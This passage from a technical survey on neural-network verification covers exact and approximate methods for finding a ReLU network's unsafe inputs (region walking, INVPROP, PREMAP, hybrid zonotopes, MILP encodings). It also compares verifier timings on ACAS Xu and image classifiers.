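An algorithm can also explore the input set directly, starting from a single input. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, run the network on that input to see which neurons are on. This determines the path, and with it the inequalities of the linear region and the affine map $A_p x + c_p$. The unsafe inputs in the region are those that satisfy

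$$HA_p\,x \le g - Hc_p$$

as well as the region's own inequalities. The program then crosses each face of the region into a neighbouring region and repeats the process until it finds no new regions.

Most of a region's inequalities are redundant, so the program must first find which ones form faces. This takes at most one LP per inequality, and a quick bounding-box test can remove up to 90% of the redundant ones beforehand. To cross a face, the program switches the neuron that defines it. If several neurons define the same face, the program may have to switch all of them at once. Vincent and Schwager give a rule for doing this and prove it correct. A chain of neighbours connects any two regions, so the walk reaches them all.

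In the example network, a walk from (0.9, 0) starts in the triangle where both neurons are on. It crosses the two diagonals to reach the upper and lower triangles, and from either of these it can reach the fourth triangle, where both neurons are off. The first and fourth triangles touch only at the origin, so they don't count as neighbours.

This method can stop at the first unsafe region, and if interrupted, the regions it has already processed are still usable. It also needs little working memory because, after processing a region, it can move the polytope and the affine map to disk and keep only the list of on and off neurons in memory. Vincent and Schwager compared it with three other programs on ACAS Xu property 3, using one core each on a 2013 laptop. The times are in seconds.

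| Network | Result | Region walking | Face lattices | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-7 | unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| 1-8 | unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| 3-8 | safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| 5-6 | safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

The two results of 0.01 seconds are times to the first unsafe region, which was probably at or near the starting point, and don't show how long it takes to collect every unsafe input. The times for the safe networks are a better guide, because the program had to visit every region. On those networks, it took about twice as long as the face-lattice method. The comparison also leaves out nnenum, which by 2020 could already stop early. Property 3 was never meant to apply to three of the networks, including 1-7 and 1-8, so these violations don't indicate a fault in ACAS Xu.

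The method's largest example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera. Vincent and Schwager combined the controller, a learned model of the camera images and a learned model of the aircraft's motion into one ReLU network. Its two inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The network had 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours on a desktop with two Intel Xeon processors, or about 1.7 seconds per region. The first version of the method, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020), traced a learned pendulum model 50 time steps forwards and backwards by treating repeated applications of the network as one much deeper network.

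The walk can skip most regions if the network is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous and one-to-one, with a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so the program only has to continue from regions that contain part of the preimage. For a learned model of an oscillator, this reduced the search from 33,946 regions to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to 1 minute.

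This shortcut can miss unsafe inputs in other networks. Take $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - \tfrac{1}{2})$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, and let outputs of 0.25 or more be unsafe. The unsafe inputs run from −1 to −0.75 and from 0.75 to 1, and the region between −½ and ½ is completely safe. A walk that started on the right and stopped at the safe region would never reach the unsafe inputs on the left.

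Xu and colleagues' algorithm walks between the regions of the first layer, and inside each of those it walks between the regions of the second layer, and so on. Before the walk at each level, it discards the neurons that don't switch inside the current region. Xu and colleagues prove that the algorithm visits every region that meets a given closed convex input set. In one of their examples, a network with 20 neurons has 91 regions, but the algorithm visits only the eight that meet a small input box.

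The same walk can find the smallest change to an input that alters its classification. Within each region, this is a convex optimisation problem. Whenever the program finds a smaller change, it shrinks the search area and skips regions too far away to contain a better answer.

### Enclosing the unsafe inputs from outside and inside

All these exact methods slow down as the number of regions grows, so for larger networks, approximating the set of unsafe inputs may be the only practical choice. An outer approximation contains every unsafe input and possibly some safe ones, while an inner approximation contains only unsafe inputs but can miss some.

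The INVPROP algorithm from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes outer approximations. For a chosen direction, it finds a lower bound on the position of the unsafe inputs along that direction. Each bound defines a halfspace that contains them all, and the intersection of these halfspaces is a convex outer approximation. In the example network, the tightest convex outer approximation is the rectangle with $0.5 \le x_1 \le 1$, which covers 25% of the input square, while the exact unsafe set covers 14.06%.

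To find a limit on $x_1$, the algorithm adds a penalty for safe outputs. Every unsafe input has $1.5 - y \le 0$, so for any $\gamma \ge 0$ its value of $x_1$ is at least

$$x_1 + \gamma\,(1.5 - y).$$

The relaxed star set from earlier gives $y \le 2 + x_1$. With $\gamma = 1$, the expression is therefore at least $x_1 + 1.5 - 2 - x_1 = -0.5$, so every unsafe input has $x_1 \ge -0.5$. INVPROP chooses values such as $\gamma$ by gradient ascent, which can run on a GPU and doesn't need an LP solver. Any choice gives a valid limit, and gradient ascent searches for a tighter one.

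The new limit also narrows the neurons' input ranges. With $x_1 \ge -0.5$, the lower bound on each neuron's input rises from −2 to −1.5. This tightens the triangle relaxation, and repeating the calculation gives $x_1 \ge -0.19$. The next round gives $x_1 \ge 0.01$, and the limit eventually approaches ⅓. The true limit is 0.5, and splitting the input square would reduce the remaining gap. On one control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that this repeated tightening reduced the volume of the outer approximation by four orders of magnitude.

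Enclosing the unsafe inputs can also prove that there are none. Suppose again that outputs of 3 or more are unsafe in the example network, which the relaxed star set narrowly failed to prove safe. Combining $y \ge 3$ with $y \le 2 + x_1$ gives $x_1 \ge 1$, which leaves only the right-hand edge of the square. On that edge, neither neuron's input is negative, so the output is $2x_1 = 2$. No input is therefore unsafe, and the proof needs no splits.

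INVPROP is now part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition. On two control problems, Kotha and colleagues reported approximations 2,500 and 257 times tighter than those of earlier work, computed about three times as fast. They also used INVPROP to help prove the robustness of an image classifier with 167,000 neurons, but that result doesn't show that the method can accurately describe the unsafe inputs of such a large network.

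*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes inner and outer approximations of the set of unsafe inputs, each as a union of polytopes that don't overlap. The method bounds the network's output by linear functions of the input. Inputs where even the lower bound is unsafe must be unsafe, so they belong to the inner approximation, while inputs where the upper bound is safe can be left out of the outer one. The method then splits the remaining region, either at an input value or where a neuron switches, and repeats the process with tighter bounds.

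For the example network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z$ gives the lower bound $y \ge 2x_1$, so every input with $x_1 \ge 0.75$ is certainly unsafe. These inputs form a rectangle of area 0.5, which covers 89% of the unsafe inputs. Other choices of bound cover less. For example, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0$ for the second neuron gives $y \ge x_1 + x_2$, which covers only a triangle of area 0.125. Zhang and colleagues optimise the choice of bounds to maximise the covered volume.

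The user can stop the program at any time or set a target for accuracy. On nine networks for vertical collision avoidance, *PREMAP* (2024) reports inner approximations that covered at least 90% of the true volume and outer approximations that exceeded it by at most 10%. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on handwritten-digit classifiers. Their 2025 version reached the same accuracy as their previous method in about half the computing time.

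The CORA toolbox uses outer approximations only to help decide whether a network is safe. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the version that took fourth place in 2025 repeatedly encloses the unsafe inputs while splitting both inputs and neurons. NNV's exact mode can still construct the complete set of unsafe inputs.

| Method | Compared with the true unsafe input set | Largest case |
|---|---|---|
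| Star sets, Tran and colleagues | exact | 300 neurons and 5 inputs, with 421 pieces |
| Backward computation, Matoba and Fleuret | exact | 16 neurons and 2 inputs |
| Region walking, Vincent and Schwager | exact | 93,298 regions and 2 inputs |
| INVPROP, Kotha and colleagues | contains all of it | a controller for a quadrotor with 6 state variables; 167,000 neurons when used for verification |
| PREMAP, Zhang and colleagues | one set inside it and one around it | classifiers of handwritten digits |
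| CORA, in the report by Kaulen and colleagues | contains all of it | nine competition benchmarks, some with colour images |

### From unsafe inputs to a better network

A map of the unsafe inputs can reveal faults that don't show up in an accuracy score. Matoba and Fleuret describe a highly accurate collision-avoidance network, built by other researchers, that has small islands of "strong right" advice inside a region of "weak right". A pilot could be told to turn hard right, then gently right, then hard right again, even while the danger kept decreasing. The network's builders had mapped its advice by running it on a fine grid of inputs, which can miss islands smaller than the grid spacing. A map made from exact preimages includes islands of any size.

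Exact preimages also help analyze a flight over many steps. An earlier analysis divided the possible positions and angles into cells and computed where the aircraft could go from each. If a cell lies across the boundary between two advisories, the analysis allows for both and so includes some movements that can't happen. Matoba and Fleuret found that at least 1% of the cells had this problem when each of three axes was divided into 200 parts, and such errors can build up over some 40 steps. They propose computing the preimage of each advisory once and intersecting it with the reachable positions at every step, which avoids the error.

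Tran and colleagues suggest using the unsafe input set to generate examples for training, and the repair method in Veritex also relies on retraining. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the linear regions, so the old unsafe input set no longer applies. Only a new verification can show that the repair has worked and hasn't created unsafe outputs elsewhere.

A repair should also preserve the network's outputs on safe inputs. In the example network, where outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe, multiplying the output by 0.7 would lower its maximum from 2 to 1.4 and make the network safe. But this would change the output on 75% of the input square, when only 14% of the square is unsafe. Adding a neuron that subtracts $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1.4)$ would also limit the output to 1.4, but would change it on only about 17% of the square.

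The unsafe input set could also help monitor a network during use. When a sensor gives only a range of possible inputs, a monitor can use the set to check whether any input in that range is unsafe. If the exact input is available, the monitor doesn't need the set, because it can run the network and check the output. The set can also provide an early warning when a network controls a moving system. Kotha and colleagues give the example of a robot near an obstacle, where the preimage of the obstacle contains all the positions and speeds from which the robot will hit it one step later. Repeating the calculation gives warnings further ahead. An outer approximation suits this purpose because it can raise false alarms but never misses a collision that the model predicts.

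## Can one compact set replace the list of pieces?

The exact methods described so far all store the reachable set as a list with one entry per piece. A hybrid zonotope stores the same union as a single object, whose size depends on the number of neurons instead of the number of pieces. Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, introduced it for systems that switch between several linear modes. It is the set

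$$\{\, c + G^c\xi^c + G^b\xi^b \;:\; -1 \le \xi^c_j \le 1,\;\; \xi^b_j \in \{-1, 1\},\;\; A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b \,\}.$$

The centre $c$ and the columns of $G^c$ and $G^b$ play the same role as a star set's centre and basis vectors. The coefficients $\xi^c$ are continuous, while the coefficients $\xi^b$ are binary, each either −1 or 1. Linear equations connect the two kinds of coefficient. Without the binary coefficients and the equations, the set would be a plain zonotope.

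If we fix every binary, the term $G^b\xi^b$ only moves the centre, and $A^b\xi^b$ only changes the right-hand side of the equations. The result is a zonotope cut by linear equations, which is a polytope. Any bounded polytope can be written in this form, because an extra coefficient can take up the slack in an inequality and turn it into an equation. Each choice of binaries gives one polytope, possibly empty, so a hybrid zonotope with $n_b$ binaries is a union of up to $2^{n_b}$ polytopes.

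### One binary for each neuron

Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, encode a ReLU neuron with four continuous coefficients, one binary and two equations. Let $z$ be the neuron's input, between $-a$ and $a$, and let $h$ be its output. After some rearranging, their encoding is

$$z = \tfrac{a}{2}(\xi_1 + \xi_2), \qquad h = \tfrac{a}{2}(1 + \xi_1),$$

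$$\xi_1 - \xi_3 = \beta - 1, \qquad \xi_2 - \xi_4 = \beta + 1.$$

If the binary $\beta$ is 1, the last equation becomes $\xi_2 - \xi_4 = 2$. Both variables lie between −1 and 1, so $\xi_2 = 1$ and $\xi_4 = -1$. Then $z = h$, and the neuron is on. If $\beta = -1$, the other equation forces $\xi_1 = -1$. Then $h = 0$, and $z$ can take any value from $-a$ to 0, so the neuron is off.

To represent a whole network, the program adds one equation per neuron that sets its input to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias. A network with $N$ neurons therefore needs $4N$ continuous coefficients, $N$ binaries and $3N$ equations, in addition to the input set's own coefficients. This construction requires solving no LPs and keeps each input linked to its output, as a star set does.

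This linear growth improved on *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), whose exact sets grew exponentially. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) independently achieved linear growth by joining the two line segments of the ReLU's graph. Its version uses six continuous coefficients and five equations per neuron, but still one binary coefficient.

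The example network needs two binaries, ten continuous coefficients (two for the inputs and eight for the neurons) and six equations. An ACAS Xu network needs at most 300 binaries, with 1,205 continuous coefficients and 900 equations. Those equations consist mostly of the 12,750 weights that lead into the hidden neurons. The set is compact because it is essentially a copy of the network in a form that allows set operations.

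Most combinations of values for the binary variables give an empty set, for the same reason that most paths are impossible. The ACAS Xu rows below combine the binary count with the numbers of pieces that enumeration found.

| Network and input set | Binaries | Combinations | Non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ortiz and colleagues: approximation of $\cos x_1 + \sin x_2$ | 40 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 829 |
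| Ortiz and colleagues: controller, one step | 12 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Ortiz and colleagues: the same controller over five steps, from a small starting square | 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 8 |
| ACAS Xu network 2-8, property 3 | 300 | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | 421 |
| ACAS Xu network 3-3, property 9 | 300 | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | 338,600 |

The last two sets are the same size because each has one binary variable per neuron, but one has 800 times as many pieces as the other. You therefore can't tell from a hybrid zonotope's size how hard it will be to use.

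### Where the exponential work goes

To check for unsafe outputs, a program adds the unsafe set's conditions to the equations and tests whether any coefficients satisfy them all. Because some coefficients are binary, this is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) instead of an LP. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) notes that this problem is NP-complete.

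The emptiness question could hardly be easy, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete and building the hybrid zonotope takes little more than copying the weights. If emptiness were easy to check, the two steps together would verify any ReLU network quickly. Any other exact description that was equally easy to build would have the same problem.

The example network shows what the solver does. Suppose again that outputs of 3 or more are unsafe. A typical MILP solver first lets each binary take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the problem into an LP. In the encoding above, this replaces each neuron with the region

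$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \tfrac{1}{2}(a + z).$$

With $a = 2$, this is the same triangle as in the relaxed star set, so the solver has to branch. It examines five LPs before it finds the network safe. These LPs correspond to the five sets that nnenum checks when it over-approximates first.

With 300 binary variables, a complete search tree would have $2^{300}$ leaves. A solver normally visits far fewer because a single LP can rule out many combinations, but the worst case is still exponential. Building the compact set postpones the search through the paths until the set is queried.

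The timings from Zhang, Zhang and Xu fit this account. They checked whether a simple model of a moving object could enter an unsafe region within five steps. Its controller had 15 neurons, plus two more to limit its output. On a desktop with an Intel Core i9-12900K, building the sets took 0.007 seconds. Solving the MILPs, which had up to 85 binary variables, took 0.560 seconds, 80 times as long. The exact sets proved the system safe, whereas two over-approximating methods raised false alarms.

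Other questions that are simple for a list also become searches:

- The highest value of an output requires one MILP, and the lowest requires another. With a list of star sets, each requires one LP per piece.
- Drawing the set requires finding the non-empty combinations, which amounts to enumerating the pieces. Bird and colleagues store these combinations in binary trees so that later steps can skip the empty ones.
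- A new unsafe set requires a new MILP. Properties 1 and 2 of ACAS Xu have the same inputs, so one list of star sets could settle both with LPs alone.

Computing the list of pieces once may therefore take less time overall than running a MILP solver for each of many questions about the same input set, provided that the list fits in memory. For a single question, the solver may find the answer without examining most of the pieces.

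So far, researchers have mostly solved exact queries on small networks. Ortiz and colleagues trained a ten-neuron classifier to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, and it labelled 99.5% of 2,163 test images correctly. They computed its exact output range over boxes around the average image of each digit. Boxes extending about 0.3 standard deviations per pixel already contained some misclassified images. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that offers hybrid zonotopes as one of its set types, but reports that the difficulty of the MILPs currently limits hybrid zonotopes to small networks.

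### Control loops, forwards and backwards

The compact form helps most when a network acts repeatedly. Suppose the network sets the control value $u = f(x)$ and the plant's next state is $Ax + Bu$. Ortiz and colleagues build the set of all pairs $(x, f(x))$ once. At each step they restrict it to the states reached so far and apply the matrix $(A \;\; B)$ to get the next reachable set. Each step adds $4N$ continuous coefficients, $N$ binaries and $3N + n$ equations, where $n$ is the number of state variables. Running the 100-neuron cruise controller from the NNV tests for 50 steps adds 5,000 binaries, whereas the star-set method could produce $10^{15}$ sets. A MILP with 5,000 binaries may still be impossible to solve in practice.

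Zhang, Zhang and Xu use the same pairs to work backward in time. They keep the pairs whose next state lies in a target set and then drop the control value, which leaves exactly the states that lead to the target. Repeating this goes back further. For a learned pendulum model with 12 neurons, they built 50 such sets in 0.891 seconds, while Vincent and Schwager's region-walking program took 69.844 seconds.

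That comparison overstates the gain. Region walking produces an explicit list of polytopes, but a hybrid zonotope leaves the polytopes implicit. The set for five steps back has 60 binary variables, and it takes further work to find that only 31 combinations of their values give non-empty polytopes. The two programs were also written in different languages.

These results are exact only if the plant is linear or is itself a ReLU network. For other nonlinear plants, *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) computes over-approximations.

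*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the exact method to recurrent networks, which carry hidden values from one time step to the next. The hybrid zonotopes for consecutive steps share coefficients, so the program can combine a layer's old and new values without treating them as independent. In the main test, one recurrent network models two carts connected by springs and another controls them, with 12 hidden neurons in total. The exact sets for steps 2 to 5 needed only 3, 5, 6 and 9 binary variables.

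### Using fewer binaries

Those numbers are low because a neuron needs a binary variable only if its input can be either positive or negative. Finding exact input ranges from a hybrid zonotope would require solving two MILPs per neuron, so Zhang and Xu (2026) use CROWN's linear bounds, which are faster to compute. Looser bounds leave the set exact but can add unnecessary binary variables. On ACAS Xu network 2-8 with property 4, the relaxed star set left the input signs of 97 neurons undetermined, so with the same bounds a hybrid zonotope would need 97 binary variables instead of 300.

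Zhang and Xu also let the user limit the number of binary variables. For a neuron with input range $l$ to $u$, the triangle relaxation has area $-lu/2$. The program keeps the neurons with the largest triangles exact and relaxes the rest. Raising the limit never makes the set larger. Once the limit covers every undecided neuron, the set is exact.

A larger budget doesn't always help with a particular question, though. In the example network, both triangles have an area of 2. With one neuron exact and the other relaxed, the highest output is still 3, the same as with no binaries. Adding the second binary lowers it to 2. The score measures how much a relaxation adds at one neuron, which may have little to do with the unsafe set.

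For image classifiers, *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) also removes neurons that have little influence on the next layer. It adds an interval to the next layer's biases to cover the resulting error, so the set becomes an over-approximation. Zhang and Xu compared the method with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that optimises its bounds, on 1,000 images for each of two digit classifiers. The two methods proved almost the same share of images robust under the two weaker attacks. Under the strongest attack on the larger classifier, hybrid zonotopes proved 68.8% of images robust and α-CROWN 66.7%, but hybrid zonotopes took 3.6 seconds per image and α-CROWN took 0.7.

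On a classifier of small colour photographs, the same method removed about 94% of 62,464 neurons. Zhang and Xu describe this as a 90% reduction in each layer, but with the larger perturbation, the last hidden layer kept 269 of its 512 neurons. Removing the neurons and computing the set took 3.19 seconds on average. The paper gives no robustness rate for this classifier, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much computation it takes to query a set of that size.

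Another option is to do more work during construction so that queries become easier. A sharp hybrid zonotope is a set whose relaxation, with every binary allowed to vary between −1 and 1, is exactly the convex hull of the union. A MILP solver therefore starts from the tightest possible convex bound. The numerical example in *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) describes the inputs for which the output of a network with two inputs and 20 neurons exceeds a threshold. The relaxation of the sharp set has 2,047 coefficients and 1,792 equations. The ordinary encoding of the whole network would have about 100 coefficients and 60 equations, so some of the work has moved back from querying to construction.

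### Writing the network as constraints

A verifier can also give a MILP solver the network directly, without defining a set. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, describe each neuron by four inequalities:

$$h \ge z, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le z + M\delta, \qquad h \le M(1 - \delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is 0 or 1, and $M$ is a number larger than any input the neuron can receive. The inequalities give $h = z$ when $\delta = 0$ and $h = 0$ when $\delta = 1$. Lomuscio and Maganti proved that an unsafe output is reachable exactly when these inequalities and those of the input and unsafe sets have a common solution. They used the method to prove three properties of a pole-balancing controller with 48 neurons. One is that the controller favors pushing the cart to the right when the pole leans right.

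This encoding also needs one binary variable per neuron, so two for the example network and at most 300 for ACAS Xu. It needs only one continuous variable per neuron, compared with four in the hybrid zonotope. If $\delta$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the upper limit on $h$ becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(M + z)$, which gives the same triangle as before when $M = a$. For a single safety question, the hybrid zonotope therefore gives the solver no tighter a relaxation than the 2017 constraints do.

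The advantage of this representation is that the result of one operation can be the input to the next. To keep only the outputs, a program deletes the rows of $c$, $G^c$ and $G^b$ that belong to other quantities and leaves the equations unchanged. With a halfspace description, this projection would require eliminating variables. To connect the network to a plant, the program multiplies by a matrix and intersects two sets. A programmer could get the same results with Lomuscio and Maganti's constraints by copying them for every time step, but would have to keep track of the variables by hand. *zonoLAB* (2023), a Matlab toolbox, provides the set operations.

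The set of pairs $(x, f(x))$ doesn't depend on the input region, so a program can also use it for many regions. Chung and Kousik use a related property to train safe networks. They find the smallest factor $r^*$ by which the input set can be scaled while its outputs still touch the unsafe set. The network is safe exactly when $r^* > 1$. In the example network, scaling the input square by $r$ gives outputs from 0 to $2r$, so $r^*$ is 1.5 if outputs of 3 or more are unsafe, and 0.75 if the threshold is 1.5. They adjust the weights during training to increase $r^*$, then use a MILP to confirm that the network is safe. The method worked for networks with up to 240 neurons.

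To re-use a set, we have to choose $a$ large enough for every region that someone may ask about later, and a larger $a$ can loosen the bound from the first LP. If we built the example network's set with $a = 10$ instead of 2, the final answer would still be exact, but the first LP on the original square would allow outputs up to 11 instead of 3. Recomputing the neuron ranges for each new region avoids this looser bound, but repeats some of the work that re-use avoids.

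## When is set propagation better than constraint solving?

Constraint solving determines whether a safety property holds by searching for an input in $\mathcal{X}$ with an unsafe output, without computing the reachable set. This can take far less or far more work than computing and checking every piece of the reachable set, depending on the network, the input set and the property.

### How the solvers search

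SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine logical case analysis with a method for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex and its successor Marabou build on the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve LPs. As Bak and colleagues explain, these solvers give each neuron one variable for its input and another for its output. They find values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repair the pairs that violate the ReLU. They split a neuron into on and off cases only when repairs aren't enough. NeuralSAT, a newer SMT-style tool, also records each combination of on/off choices that leads to a contradiction, so that it can skip that combination elsewhere in the search.

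Mixed-integer programming uses binary variables for the on/off choices, as in the encoding by Lomuscio and Maganti. If the LP that allows these variables to take fractional values has no solution, the network is safe. Otherwise, the solver fixes one variable at each of its two values and solves the LP again for each case.

Branch-and-bound verifiers follow the same pattern but usually replace the LPs with bounds that take less time to compute. They bound the outputs over a region of inputs and discard the region if the bounds exclude every unsafe output. Otherwise, they split the region in two and bound each half. ReluVal and its successor Neurify use interval methods and choose where to split using the network's gradients. α,β-CROWN bounds each neuron between two linear functions, tightens these bounds by gradient ascent and processes many regions at once on a GPU. According to Kaulen and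 colleagues, its 2025 version can also remove the safe part of a region that it can't discard whole. On one family of control problems, this more than halved the running time.

### The distance to the unsafe set

A solver's work depends on how close the unsafe outputs are to the reachable ones. Plain exact propagation follows every path however far away they are. The example network, whose outputs run from 0 to 2, shows the difference. Suppose a solver uses the triangle relaxation, which allows outputs up to 3 on the whole input square:

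- If the unsafe outputs begin above 3, one bound proves the network safe.
- If they begin above 2 but no higher than 3, the solver has to split, and it bounds five regions before it finishes.
- If they begin at 2 or lower, the first LP already leads to a violation. Its highest value occurs only where $x_1 = 1$, and running the network on any such input gives an output of exactly 2.

Exact propagation computes the same four pieces in every case, although a depth-first search can stop early if one of them is unsafe. Propagation therefore does less work than the solver only when the unsafe outputs lie just beyond the reachable ones.

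ACAS Xu property 1, with its limit of 1,500, is the extreme case of a distant unsafe set. Neurify can prove it with very coarse bounds, and Bak and colleagues concede that Neurify is the clear winner on every network with this property. They also question the property itself, because the system chooses its advice by comparing the five scores, so the absolute value of any single score has no effect.

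When the unsafe set is close to the reachable set, a solver can spend a lot of time computing bounds that fail to prove safety. The refinement mode in nnenum, which narrows the difference between set propagation and constraint solving, has the same drawback.

### What the pieces cost in memory

A program that keeps the reachable set has to store every piece. As an illustrative estimate, take a star set in a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, with 50 dimensions, five coefficients and 150 inequalities. It contains

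$$\underbrace{50}_{\text{centre}} + \underbrace{50 \times 5}_{\text{basis vectors}} + \underbrace{150 \times 5 + 150}_{\text{predicate}} = 1{,}200$$

numbers, or 9.6 kB at eight bytes each. At that size, the 338,600 pieces of property 9 take about 3.3 GB.

The least certain number here is the 150 inequalities per piece. No piece can have more than 310, which would give a total of 5.9 GB if they all had that many. The average can't be below about 28, which would give 1.3 GB, because the input box contributes ten inequalities and a tree of two-way splits with 338,600 leaves has an average depth of at least 18. Mapping the finished pieces to the network's five outputs reduces the centre and basis vectors from 300 numbers to 30 per piece, which lowers the total from 3.3 GB to 2.5 GB at 150 inequalities per piece.

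An ordinary laptop can hold any of these amounts, but property 7 would require far more storage. nnenum followed hundreds of millions of paths on it, and storing even 100 million pieces at 9.6 kB each would take 960 GB.

Depth-first search avoids the memory problem because its waiting branches take less than 3 MB at this size. However, it does not store the reachable set, so the program has to follow all the paths again to check a different unsafe set later for the same inputs. An engineer who knows all the properties at the start can avoid this by checking each piece against all of them before discarding it.

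Star sets for image classifiers take far more memory than those for ACAS Xu. A computer with 384 GB of memory could hold about 40 million of the ACAS Xu star sets, but only about 35,000 of the largest ones for the digit classifier with 140 neurons. In 2019, the exact method of Tran and colleagues ran out of memory on this classifier and exceeded the one-hour limit on four other digit classifiers, which had 250 to 4,000 neurons. When it did finish, it gave a better answer than the relaxed star set, proving the 140-neuron classifier stable for changes of up to 0.0058 per pixel rather than 0.0048.

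A branch-and-bound solver needs much less memory for each open region. If it splits only on neurons, all the regions share the input box and the weights, so each one needs little more than its on/off choices and a lower and upper bound for every neuron. For this classifier, that comes to a few kilobytes. Not every solver could benefit from this in 2019. Tran and colleagues report that Reluplex couldn't handle the digit classifiers because they have too many inputs.

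### Timings from 2019 and 2020

The early comparisons used ACAS Xu, whose five inputs favour set propagation. In 2019, Tran and colleagues compared exact star sets with Reluplex on 17 cases. Star sets were 18.9 times as fast on average, with speedups ranging from 4 (on property 1) to 62. But they ran on 90 cores, while Reluplex did not use parallel processing. On network 2-8 with property 3, the only case with a published single-core time, star sets took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653.

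The advantage on that network therefore came from splitting the work among cores. The choice of cases also matters because all 17 were safe, so Reluplex could not stop early by finding a violation.

The 2020 paper on NNV compared the tools on more similar hardware. Tran and colleagues ran each tool on all 45 networks, using four cores of a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor. The times are totals in seconds.

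| Tool | Method | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | branch and bound on the inputs | 416 | 27 |
| NNV | exact star sets | 1,371 | 470 |
| Marabou | SMT | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| Reluplex | SMT | 28,454 | 11,880 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | SMT on parts of the input set | 111,880 | 25,110 |

On property 3, exact star sets were 21 times as fast as Reluplex. Even if Reluplex used only one of the four cores, that explains at most a factor of four. NNV also solved fewer LPs than it had in 2019. ReluVal was 3 times as fast as exact star sets on property 3 and 17 times as fast on property 4. So by 2020 set propagation had become faster than the SMT solvers on these problems, but it was still slower than ReluVal, the best branch-and-bound tool in the test.

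The paper's text defines "SAT" as safe, but its table lists three networks under "SAT" and 42 under "UNSAT" for property 3, and the relaxed star set's 29 proofs of safety also appear under "UNSAT". The table must therefore use the solvers' convention, in which "SAT" means that an input satisfies the conditions for a violation. Under that reading, 42 networks are safe, which agrees with the earlier results, and the times are unaffected.

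Bak and colleagues compared the exact mode of nnenum with newer solvers on a six-core laptop. Of the four tools tested on properties 1 to 4, only nnenum finished all 180 instances within ten minutes each. Neurify was faster on most of the instances it finished, and it solved 80 of them in the 0.6 seconds nnenum takes to start Python. When property 1 was left out, nnenum was generally faster than Neurify on instances that took more than about two seconds.

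Set propagation did best on property 9. nnenum proved it in 88 seconds, compared with 318 for ERAN, 393 for Neurify and 15,235 for Marabou. ERAN combines over-approximation with mixed-integer programming, and its developers had programmed it to divide the input box into 6,300 parts for this property. The 318 seconds don't include the time they spent finding a number that works.

Comparisons between methods depend heavily on the quality of the code. On property 9, the exact mode of NNV took 12,576 seconds, which is about 30 times slower than Neurify, while nnenum, which follows the same paths as NNV, was more than four times faster than Neurify. Testing only NNV would therefore have given a misleading picture of set propagation. Even nnenum might run faster with a different LP solver, because it used the free solver GLPK, while some of its rivals used the commercial solver Gurobi, which is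 probably faster.

On unsafe networks, the time depends on how soon each search reaches a violation. For property 8, nnenum found one in 0.7 seconds and Neurify took 64 seconds. For property 7, nnenum took 5,948 seconds and Neurify took 804.

### Image classifiers

Set propagation loses its advantage on most image problems. The most detailed evidence comes from König's (2025) doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. König tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings. Each problem was to determine whether an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel can change by up to 0.012, or about three of 255 brightness levels. The five verifiers without GPU support had one processor core, one hour and 3 GB of memory per problem.

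| Tool | Method | Handwritten digits, of 2,500 | Colour photographs, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | symbolic intervals with splitting | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | star sets | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | SMT | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | symbolic intervals with splitting | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | branch and bound | 358 | 307 |

On the digits, nnenum nearly matched the best of the other four. All 746 of its failures were out-of-memory errors. When König raised the memory limit to 30 GB, nnenum still failed on 667 problems, this time because it had too many sets to process within the time limit.

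The colour photographs have 3,072 inputs each, compared with 784 for the digits. Every tool failed on at least 1,400 of the photograph problems because of software errors, mostly related to the structure of the networks, which left at most 1,100 problems for comparing the methods. nnenum solved 76 of these and ran out of memory on the other 1,024. Of the 972 photograph problems that at least one of the five tools solved, 946 were violations, so the task was mostly to find a single bad input. Set propagation is poorly suited to this if it has to work through huge star sets before it reaches an output.

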